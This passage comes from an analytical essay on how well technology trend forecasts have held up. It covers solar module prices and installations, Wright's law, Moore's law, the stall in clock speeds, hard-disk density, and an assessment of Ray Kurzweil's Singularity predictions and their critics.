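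There is no single world price to compare with this. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), gives average prices for modules sold in Europe in 2025 of $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides. pv magazine USA (2025) put large modules of the dominant cell type at $0.11 in Europe that August. American buyers paid more, partly because of import tariffs. The US median was $0.285 from November 2025 to February 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *Anza*. The general US price level has risen by a little over a third since 2013, so these amounts need to be adjusted for inflation.

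| Module price per watt | As reported | In 2013 dollars, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, dominant cell type, August 2025 | $0.11 | $0.08 |
| Europe, high-efficiency, 2025 average | $0.15 | $0.11 |
| Europe, bifacial, 2025 average | $0.27 | $0.20 |
| United States, median, winter 2025–26 | $0.285 | $0.21 |
| Central forecast for 2025 | – | $0.25 |

Every price falls inside the interval but below the central forecast, which was too high by a factor of 1.2 to 3, depending on the market. Assuming in 2013 that the price would stay at $0.82 would have given an estimate too high by a factor of 4 to 10. Under the forecast, a price of $0.08 or less had a probability of about 9%, so even the cheapest of these modules would be only weak evidence against the model.

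The success is real but modest, because an interval that spans a factor of 25 is hard to miss, and its upper end was above the price when the forecast was made. The low prices may also exaggerate the technical progress. Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity and competition pushed Chinese manufacturers to sell modules close to or below the cost of production. They write that prices had reached a floor by the end of 2025, and prices in Europe rose by 5% to 14% in early 2026 for most types of module. If manufacturers return to normal profits, the price could move back towards the forecast.

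### Forecasts of how many panels people would install

Forecasts of how many solar panels would be installed were much further off, and for years they were too low. The best-known examples come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose annual *World Energy Outlook* guides many governments and companies. In 2018 its main scenario had annual installations falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By the agency's later count, the world installed 605 GW in 2025, nearly seven times the amount in the scenario for 2035.

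This scenario was a projection based on government policies, which the IEA distinguishes from a forecast, but the same error recurred in edition after edition. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive projections with what happened. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. That implies linear growth in total capacity, but the actual total was growing by a large percentage every year.

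A study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand had mostly been accurate, while those for renewables, and solar in particular, had mostly been far too low. A straight line and an exponential stay close together for a long time when a quantity changes by a few percent a year, as total demand does, but they separate almost at once when it doubles every two or three years.

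Extrapolating the exponential would have avoided this underestimate but produced an overestimate. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy use, which had averaged 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. On that path, it would have supplied about 11% in 2025. Solar actually generated a little over 8% of the world's electricity that year, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Electricity generation accounts for roughly 40% of primary energy, so solar's share of all energy was closer to 3%.

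Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and they gave no error range for this extrapolation. The growth rate has since fallen. Dardour and colleagues count 2,393 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, including 511 GW added that year, which is annual growth of 27%. (Their figure for new capacity is lower than the IEA's partly because they count the alternating current a plant delivers to the grid, which is usually less than the rated output of its panels.) For solar power, then, the cost forecast was somewhat too cautious and the output forecast was several times too high.

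### Has the growth of solar stopped?

Annual solar installations appear to have fallen in 2026. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW for the year, down 14% from a revised 634 GW in 2025 and the first decline in more than a decade. At the end of November, BloombergNEF put the 2026 total at 556 GW. In early 2025 it had forecast 753 GW for 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), so this time its forecast was about a third too high.

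China accounts for the whole decline. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects installations there to drop from 383 GW to 243 GW. According to figures in DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026), it expects installations elsewhere to rise from 272 GW to 313 GW. The immediate cause of the decline was a reform that made Chinese solar and wind producers sell their electricity on the open market, for much less than they had received before.

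Industry observers still disagree about whether this is a temporary effect of policy or the beginning of saturation. The industry association SolarPower Europe says that the decline is not a structural slowdown, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Jenny Chase, an analyst at BloombergNEF, points to a more lasting cause. Solar plants produce most of their electricity around midday, so having many of them lowers the midday price and sometimes forces grid operators to switch plants off. She told PV Tech that this was happening "because the industry got big". This negative feedback could turn solar's growth into an S-curve, although batteries can reduce the effect by storing midday electricity for the evening.

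The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect growth to resume in 2027. They project installations of 632 GW and 658 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025. The IEA has wrongly projected flat installations many times before. It has better grounds now, because the falling midday prices and forced shutdowns are already visible. But the case for a lasting plateau is based on one year of decline in one country.

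### Does cost fall with time or with experience?

The slowdown also raises a question about the cost forecast. The forecasts so far have treated cost as a function of time, but an older idea is that cost depends on how much of a product people have made. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as production accumulated. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarises his explanation, which was that workers gained experience with the process and materials and had better tools. Wright studied only the manufacture of a fixed design, but others have since applied his result to technologies whose designs change.

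Wright's law states that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. As a formula,

cost = c·x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, c is a constant and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. For solar modules, Business Renewables Centre-Canada gives a fall of 20.2% per doubling, which corresponds to a b of about 0.33.

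If cumulative production grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, replacing x with x₀e^(gt) gives a cost proportional to e^(−bgt), which falls exponentially at the rate bg. A technology that obeys Wright's law then also follows an exponential time trend exactly, and the two laws give the same forecast, as Sahal pointed out in *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979). If cumulative solar capacity grew by 42.5% a year, as solar energy use did until 2013, Wright's law with a b of 0.33 predicts that the price falls by about 11% a year, close to the 10% that Farmer and Lafond measured.

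Past data therefore rarely show which law is right. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and colleagues compared several such laws on nearly the same set of technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend not far behind. Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied. A later backtest, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was as well, and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better over the longest periods, but few forecasts reached that far.

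If experience causes the fall in cost, a government can speed it up by subsidising production. If costs fall because of research that would have happened anyway, a government could wait and buy later at the lower price. A close correlation between production and cost doesn't show which explanation is right, because cheaper products also sell more.

Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when production stops growing at its old rate, as may now be happening with solar. If new installations fall by 14% in 2026, total capacity will grow by about 18%, compared with 27% the year before. At that growth rate, Wright's law predicts that module prices will fall by only about 5% a year, while the time trend still predicts 10%. After ten years, the price would be about 58% of today's level under Wright's law and 37% under the time trend.

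Even that gap would be hard to detect in a single technology. It is about 0.45 on the logarithmic scale, while the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast for solar modules is about 0.73, using Farmer and Lafond's parameters. Ordinary shocks could hide the difference or produce it, so a convincing test would need many technologies whose production had slowed.

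## Computer chips and hard disks: related trends that lasted and stopped

In the cost data, the fastest-improving technologies were also the least predictable, and few have improved faster than computer hardware. By 2000, the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of the clock that times a processor's steps, and the density of data on a hard disk had all been growing exponentially for years. Clock speed stopped rising within about five years. Disk density slowed around 2010 and later barely increased, while the number of transistors still doubles about every two years. Chips and disks went into the same machines and were sold to the same customers, so these trends are a good test of whether a forecaster can tell in advance which trend will last.

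### Moore's forecast and its revision

In 1965 Gordon Moore headed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. He drew a line through just five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point was the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but beyond a certain number too many circuits came out defective.

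Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he forecast that it would keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

He also checked for engineering obstacles, so his forecast did not rest on the trend alone. Engineers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 of them would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making circuits without defects. He did not expect them to overheat, because smaller components can run faster on the same power per unit of area.

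The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about two. That is very good for a forecast of roughly 1,000-fold growth from five data points.

Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Doubling every year since 1959 had produced an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected at most another factor of four from this source, because the densest memory chips had little wasted space left.

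Cleverness had accounted for between six and seven of the sixteen doublings. Without it, the other two causes would have produced a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He found this only by examining the causes of the growth separately, because the line on his chart showed no sign of slowing.

The revised pace has lasted for almost half a century. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, calculated that the number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every 1.96 years between the first one in 1971 and the Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million. Blackwell, an AI processor that Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion, about 5,000 times as many, which is again a doubling roughly every two years. Nvidia reaches this number by joining two pieces of silicon, but counting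 only one makes little difference to the doubling time.

Still, Moore's law has held less uniformly than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) notes that it is regarded as "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry, even though its terms have often changed. Moore's first forecast was about the cheapest circuits, his second was about the most complex ones, and later versions usually count the transistors on processors. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, points out that transistor count is the most favourable measure of progress in chips and that the other measures have slowed. Clock speed is the clearest example.

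### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor with a clock speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz) completes a billion cycles a second. For about three decades, smaller transistors allowed faster clocks without making chips much harder to cool. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the relationship Dennard scaling.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of s and lower its voltage by the same factor. The transistor then takes up 1/s² of the area and can switch s times as fast. The power it uses for switching is proportional to

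CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. C and V both fall by a factor of s, while f rises by s, so the power falls to 1/s², exactly as much as the area. A chip of the same size can hold s² times as many transistors, run them s times as fast and give off no more heat.

This only works while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, and the current that leaks through when it is off grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By the early 2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further without losing a large share of the power to leakage. If the voltage stays the same, the fall in C and the rise in f cancel out. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, so doubling the number in a given area doubles the heat.

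Intel's earlier forecasts of clock speed had been too low. In 1989 the company predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 had close to 50 million transistors but ran at 1.5 GHz, six times 250 MHz. Intel then predicted 10 GHz at under one volt by 2005, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*.

Gelsinger forecast that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The speed forecast was a little cautious, since clock speeds had risen 50-fold in the previous decade and doubling every two years for another ten years would have led to 48 GHz. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004. *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (Naffziger, 2006) showed that speeds had levelled off near 4 GHz and gave power limits as one of the causes. In 2010 Intel's leading desktop processor had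 about 1.2 billion transistors and ran at about 3.3 GHz, so the transistor forecast was right but the speed forecast was six to nine times too high.

### A 40-terabyte disk for $40

Disk density had an even longer record. It grew by about 25% a year in some periods and 60% in others, and averaged 41% a year from 1957 to 2015, according to the Computer History Museum. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed growth of about 40% a year until 2020, which was close to the average over half a century rather than the rate of a recent period of unusually fast growth. Kryder had been chief technology officer of Seagate, a large disk manufacturer. They calculated that a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40.

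A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as more than 14 TB, also for $40. It puts the price of a typical 500-gigabyte drive in 2009 at about $100, or $200 per terabyte. The price would have had to fall 200-fold to reach $1 per terabyte, but eleven years of 40% annual growth in density would give only a 40-fold improvement, so the price projection assumed more than the density trend alone could provide.

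Neither version of the projection came close. Drives of this size reached about 1 TB per disk, or 2 TB for two disks. Gardner (2022) reported in *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* that manufacturers released no new ones between 2018 and early 2022. A 6 TB model released in 2024 needed six disks. Larger drives also cost far more per terabyte than projected. In *Has disk drive progress stalled?*, Greenspun (2019) found a 10 TB drive for $270 in July 2019, or $27 per terabyte. That was 27 times the price projected for 2020, or about nine times if the projected drive held only 14 TB. Even so, the price per terabyte had fallen by about 18% a year over the decade.

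The choice of unit matters here too. The capacity of the largest drives doubled from 10 to 20 TB between 2016 and 2021, as Tom's Hardware noted, so a chart of capacity would still show strong growth. But density rose only from 1,116 gigabits per square inch in 2015 to 1,146 in 2021, according to figures Gardner collected. Much of the extra capacity came from fitting more disks into each drive, which can't go on for long in a case of fixed size.

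Heat was also part of the problem for hard disks. A disk stores each bit in a group of tiny magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can reverse their magnetization. Materials that resist this are also harder to write on. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, from 2005, describes two ways around this. One was perpendicular recording, which stands the magnetic fields upright and soon went into production. The other was heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which briefly warms a spot on the disk while the drive writes to it. In 2008 Seagate expected to introduce HAMR in 2009, but large-scale sales began only in the 2020s.

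Disk prices were already falling more slowly before HAMR was seriously late. They stopped falling for a time after floods damaged disk factories in Thailand in 2011, and *Storage Media Update* (2020) describes a much slower decline afterwards. But the slowdown had begun in 2010, so the floods cannot be the main cause. Manufacturers also had less reason to develop small disks because flash memory became the usual storage in phones, cameras and most laptops.

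Kryder and Kim assumed 40% growth to test whether any rival could be cheaper per terabyte than disks in 2020, not to forecast the disk industry. They concluded that this would be difficult. Disks did remain cheaper than flash, although the extrapolation failed. A conclusion can still be correct in such a case if it leaves enough room for error.

### What kept the transistor count growing

Chip designers kept finding uses for more transistors after clock speeds stopped rising. Gelsinger cites a rule of thumb that doubling a processor's area makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. Two processors on the same chip can do nearly twice the work of one if the task can be split between them. Designers therefore turned to multiple processors, known as cores, and to larger on-chip memories, which use much less power than the circuits that calculate. Customers kept buying new generations of chips, and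 that revenue funded the next ones.

The research became much more expensive. In their study of the economy-wide productivity of research, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

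Bloom and colleagues estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research and development spending by the wages of highly educated workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The working-paper version (Bloom et al., 2017) gives the average decline as 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

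The 18-fold estimate is sensitive to what counts as relevant research. Bloom and colleagues put the increase at more than 75-fold in an early draft. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the estimate falls to 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues exclude major firms' spending on things other than semiconductors. The critics also show that a few further assumptions, such as a decline in the average talent of chip researchers, would make the fall in productivity disappear. But they offer no direct evidence for the size of these effects, and they themselves think it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant.

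They also object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, which treats a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a similar doubt about using constant exponential growth as the benchmark. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether inventiveness is declining, but it matters much less to a forecaster, who needs to know what another doubling will cost. On either estimate, 8-fold or 18-fold, the trend depended on an exponentially growing research budget.

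The industry also organised itself around the forecast. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers published a common roadmap, at first in the United States and later internationally. It listed how small chip features should become each year and which problems engineers had to solve by then. A new generation of chips requires machines, materials and design software from many companies, and each must begin work years ahead. A supplier has few customers if it is two years early and may lose them if it is late. With a shared timetable, each company could invest expecting the others to be ready too.

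A forecast can help to fulfil itself in this way. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) calls the extrapolation a guiding principle for the industry over almost 60 years. Its effect is hard to measure, because nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without it. But a forecast is certainly not enough to sustain a trend. The disk industry's own roadmap projected in 2014 that density would grow 30% a year and that drives would reach perhaps 100 TB by 2025, according to AIwire (2014), but the largest drive in January 2025 held 36 TB. Intel's targets for clock speed didn't lead to 10 GHz processors either.

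### Could a forecaster in 2000 have told them apart?

The growth rates alone would have been little help, since all three trends had averaged between 40% and 50% a year.

| Trend | Earlier growth per year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 42% | 1 billion in 2010 | About 1.2 billion |
| Clock speed | 48% | 20–30 GHz in 2010 | About 3.3 GHz |
| Disk density | 41% on average, 1957–2015 | 40 TB on two small disks in 2020 | About 2 TB |

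A short calculation, using physics known at the time, shows that continuing the clock speed trend would have taken much more power than continuing the transistor trend. Suppose the number of transistors and the clock speed both double every two years, the capacitance of each transistor falls by about 30%, and the voltage stays the same. Power then rises 2.8-fold every two years, or about 180-fold in ten. A processor that used 50 watts in 2000 would need 9 kilowatts in 2010. If the clock speed stays constant instead, power rises less than sixfold in ten years, and engineers can reduce that by using more memory and switching off idle parts.

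Gelsinger made a similar projection in February 2001, with the voltage still falling slightly, and concluded that business as usual would not work. He warned that chips on their existing path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade, as The Register reported in *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). The same paper contains his forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. About two years later, Intel described power as a major issue but still expected 10 to 20 GHz by 2010, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*. Intel's engineers understood the obstacle and expected to overcome it, as they had overcome others. A forecaster in 2000 had good reason to doubt that the clock-speed trend would continue, but not enough to be certain that it would stop.

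The disk trend was harder to judge. Engineers knew in 2000 that heat would eventually make smaller magnetic grains unreliable, but anyone who therefore predicted an early end to the trend would have been wrong for about a decade. Density still rose tenfold between 2005 and 2015. The Computer History Museum lists a conceptual design, published by 2002, for perpendicular recording at one terabit per square inch. Disks later stalled at just over that density. Because that figure was a design goal rather than a proven limit, the agreement may be partly luck.

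By 2009 there was much better evidence. The drive Kryder and Kim projected needed about 20 times the density at which perpendicular recording stalled, so the projection depended on successor technologies that nobody had yet brought to market. To be on course for 20 TB per disk in 2020, small drives needed about 2.7 TB per disk in 2014. The Register (2014) put them at 0.5 to 0.67 TB and concluded that the target was out of reach.

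Gelsinger saw no fundamental obstacle to shrinking transistors for at least ten years, or until the smallest features measured about 0.03 micrometres. That was a sound basis for a forecast to 2010 but not to 2025. Chips also faced a delay similar to that of disks. In 2000 Intel expected to need extreme ultraviolet light to print the chips of about 2005, but manufacturers did not use it in mass production until around 2019. In the meantime they extended the older method with better optics and repeated exposures, whereas disk makers found no comparable substitute for HAMR. Even a forecaster who knew in 2000 that both technologies would be more than ten years late would probably have expected both trends to stop.

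## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts: from a measured trend to a vision of the future

Forecasters of chips and disks predicted the hardware itself, but Ray Kurzweil uses the growth of computing to predict the future of humanity. Kurzweil is an American inventor known for early work on text and speech recognition. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his forecast that AI will match every human ability by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have merged with machines and become a billion times more intelligent, an event he calls the Singularity. A century of data on computers supports the early steps of his argument, but not its conclusion that civilisation will be transformed.

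### From cheaper computing to the Singularity

Kurzweil argued in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and at greater length in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that computing power per dollar grows exponentially or faster, so an ordinary computer will eventually match the processing power of a human brain. He predicted that researchers would then work out the software for human-level intelligence, partly by copying the brain. Machines that intelligent would design better machines, and progress would become so fast that it would transform society.

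The data concern the growth of computing power. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale the points did not form a straight line but bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He fitted this formula:

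calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The formula's doubling time is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The curve never reaches infinity because the doubling time shrinks by about 1% a year, not by a fixed share with every doubling. Kurzweil acknowledges this, and by "Singularity" he means a period when change would look infinitely fast to people today, not a mathematical singularity.

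He explains the acceleration with a simple model:

W' = kNW

Here W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computation and k is a constant. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W. If spending stays constant, knowledge grows exponentially, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge also grows exponentially. This model is hard to reconcile with the history of chips. The effective number of chip researchers rose about 18-fold in four decades, by Bloom and colleagues' estimate, yet the number of transistors grew no faster than before. Spending on computation is not the same as research effort, but the model does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

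To estimate the brain's computing power, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His formula predicts that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023. He argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in this estimate would move the date by relatively few years. A thousandfold error moves it by about ten years if computing power doubles every year, but by about twenty if doubling takes two years.

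The yearly doubling also depended on clock speeds. In Kurzweil's account, engineers doubled both the number of transistors and the speed of the circuits every two years, which made chips four times as powerful. Clock speeds then stalled. If computing per dollar had doubled only every two years after 2000, it would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power in about 2046. Multiple cores and specialised chips made up for part of the loss, so the actual delay should be shorter.

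Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He thought the most compelling way to develop the software was to scan brains in detail and copy their methods, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to do the scanning by about 2030. He could extrapolate the resolution of scanners, but he could not infer from it how long researchers would need to understand the scans. AI has since advanced mainly by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil had also mentioned this possibility, including machines that learn by reading. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045 but gives much more weight to machine learning.

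Kurzweil uses a thought experiment to argue that society will be transformed. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and concludes that one year would be like a millennium. This follows only if thinking is what limits research. Experiments, clinical trials and building factories also take time, and faster thought would shorten only part of that time.

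### A straight line through the history of life

Kurzweil presents computing as one example of a general law that covers biological evolution and all of technology. He argues in his 2001 essay that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every decade gives about 15,000 years of progress in a century, and he expects the doubling itself to speed up. But nobody can measure a "year of progress", so the doubling time is not based on measurements.

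His main evidence for the general law is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which looks like a regular acceleration over billions of years.

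The way people choose milestones can produce such a line by itself. Suppose a list contains one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap between each event and the next is 90% of the time from that event to the present, so the first gap is 900 million years and the second is 90 million. Plotting each gap against the event's age on logarithmic axes gives a perfectly straight line, whatever the events are.

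Even less regularly spaced events would fall close to the diagonal on this chart. Each event on the list must fall between the previous one and the present, so the gap between two events can't be longer than the time from the earlier one to the present. If each event falls at a random point in that interval, nine gaps out of ten will be at least a tenth of the maximum. That puts them within one power of ten of the diagonal, on a chart that covers nine or ten.

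People also tend to know more about recent events and include more of them. Someone compiling a list in 1900 could have ended it with the telegraph, the telephone and the motor car, and drawn a similar line ending in 1900. Taken literally, a diagonal line means that the gaps between events shrink to zero on the day the chart is drawn, so it can't be used to predict a later date such as 2045.

*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) argues that the data were also weaker than they looked. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected the lists, and Kurzweil took them from two of his articles. Of the 14 lists, one consisted of Modis's own guesses. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, and Modis added them. Only Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil counted the average of 13 of these lists as a fifteenth source. Using many lists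 protects against the quirks of one compiler, but not against a tendency that all the compilers share.

A forecast based on the chart would be difficult to check anyway, because there is no rule for what counts as a milestone. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Few historians would say that this happened, but an enthusiast could count every major AI release of that year as a milestone.

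### Modis's S-curves and Kurzweil's reply

Modis also argues that all natural growth follows a logistic curve and only looks exponential in its early stages. He complains that Kurzweil criticises people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper but does the same on logarithmic paper. He also objects to Kurzweil's use of R², a measure of correlation, as proof of a good fit. The objection is sound, because almost any two steadily rising curves are strongly correlated, even if one rises much faster than the other.

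Kurzweil had already answered the general point about limits in 2001. He agrees that each method of computing follows an S-curve, but says that a new method takes over when the old one approaches its limit. Computers had moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and speed per dollar had kept rising. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computation, but calculates that it will not constrain computing this century. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves lies within a larger one, which also flattens.

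This leaves open when the larger curve will flatten, and Modis's way of estimating when is poor. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of an exponential, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. Yet he places a knee on the curves for US oil production, world population and transistors, and finds it at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. From this he concludes that Kurzweil's trends have less than a hundredfold growth left after their knees. If the position of a knee depends on the scale of the chart, it can't be used to estimate the ceiling.

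Some of his forecasts of saturation have failed badly. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold before they levelled off. Nvidia's Blackwell has more than 60 times as many transistors as Poulson, the 2012 Intel processor that he cited as a sign of slowing. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for some time at 33% of the population. By 2023 about two thirds of the world's population was online.

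### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which makes his forecasts easier to check than those of most futurists. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" included predictions that he expected to come true within a few years, because they referred to decades rather than exact years.

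For an independent assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI predictions, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through them in random order and rated each on a five-point scale from true to false. They could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying about a third of the ratings, but weighting the volunteers equally made little difference to the results. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, rated the predictions more harshly.

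Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Assessment | Correct or mostly correct | Partly correct or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
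| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The rules for 2019 were slightly stricter, which may explain some of the decline. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required a prediction to be true in 2019 itself, with no two-year allowance. But more than half the ratings were plainly "false". Predictions about virtual reality did worst, including one that phone calls would routinely include convincing three-dimensional images of the other person.

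Much of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the others comes from how people interpret his wording. He counts his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counts the common use of three-dimensional chips as correct, citing image sensors and similar devices, though he also cites a forecast that stacked chips of one leading type would make up only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. He defends his prediction that displays would project images onto the eye by saying that he never claimed such displays would be common. But he had written in *Accelerating Intelligence* that in the same year "computers will disappear" and eyeglasses and contact lenses would write images onto people's retinas. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complains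 that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to refute.

The independent scores have problems too. Armstrong treated "intelligent roads are in use" and "local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" as separate predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so one wrong idea about roads scored 50%. Many other predictions also depend on one another. Nobody scored a comparison group of forecasters from 1999. A high score can also reflect caution. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and attributes it largely to very conservative predictions. High scores are also common when futurists grade themselves. *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy* reports that another futurist rated 88% of his own forecasts correct or essentially correct, about the same as Kurzweil's 86%.

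Kurzweil still had considerable successes. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He foresaw a worldwide network that would give ordinary people access to human knowledge. For 2019, the volunteers gave high marks to his prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. One commenter on Armstrong's results noted that the predictions about software, such as speech recognition and translation, had done better than those about hardware.

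The error in his hardware forecast is surprising, because hardware was the part he had extrapolated from data. He forecast that a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would match the brain. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, estimates that real machines were about 1,000 times too slow. The comparison uses an expensive desktop computer, and graphics chips did the arithmetic for neural networks much more cheaply, so the true error was probably smaller, though the forecast was still far too high.

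### Brooks and the charge of exponentialism

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the word "exponentialism" for the habit of assuming that an exponential must continue. His example in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) is Apple's iPod music player, whose largest capacity grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Doubling every year for another decade would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone of 2017 had 256. Few people wanted to carry more music than that, so the growth ended for economic reasons before engineers reached a physical limit.

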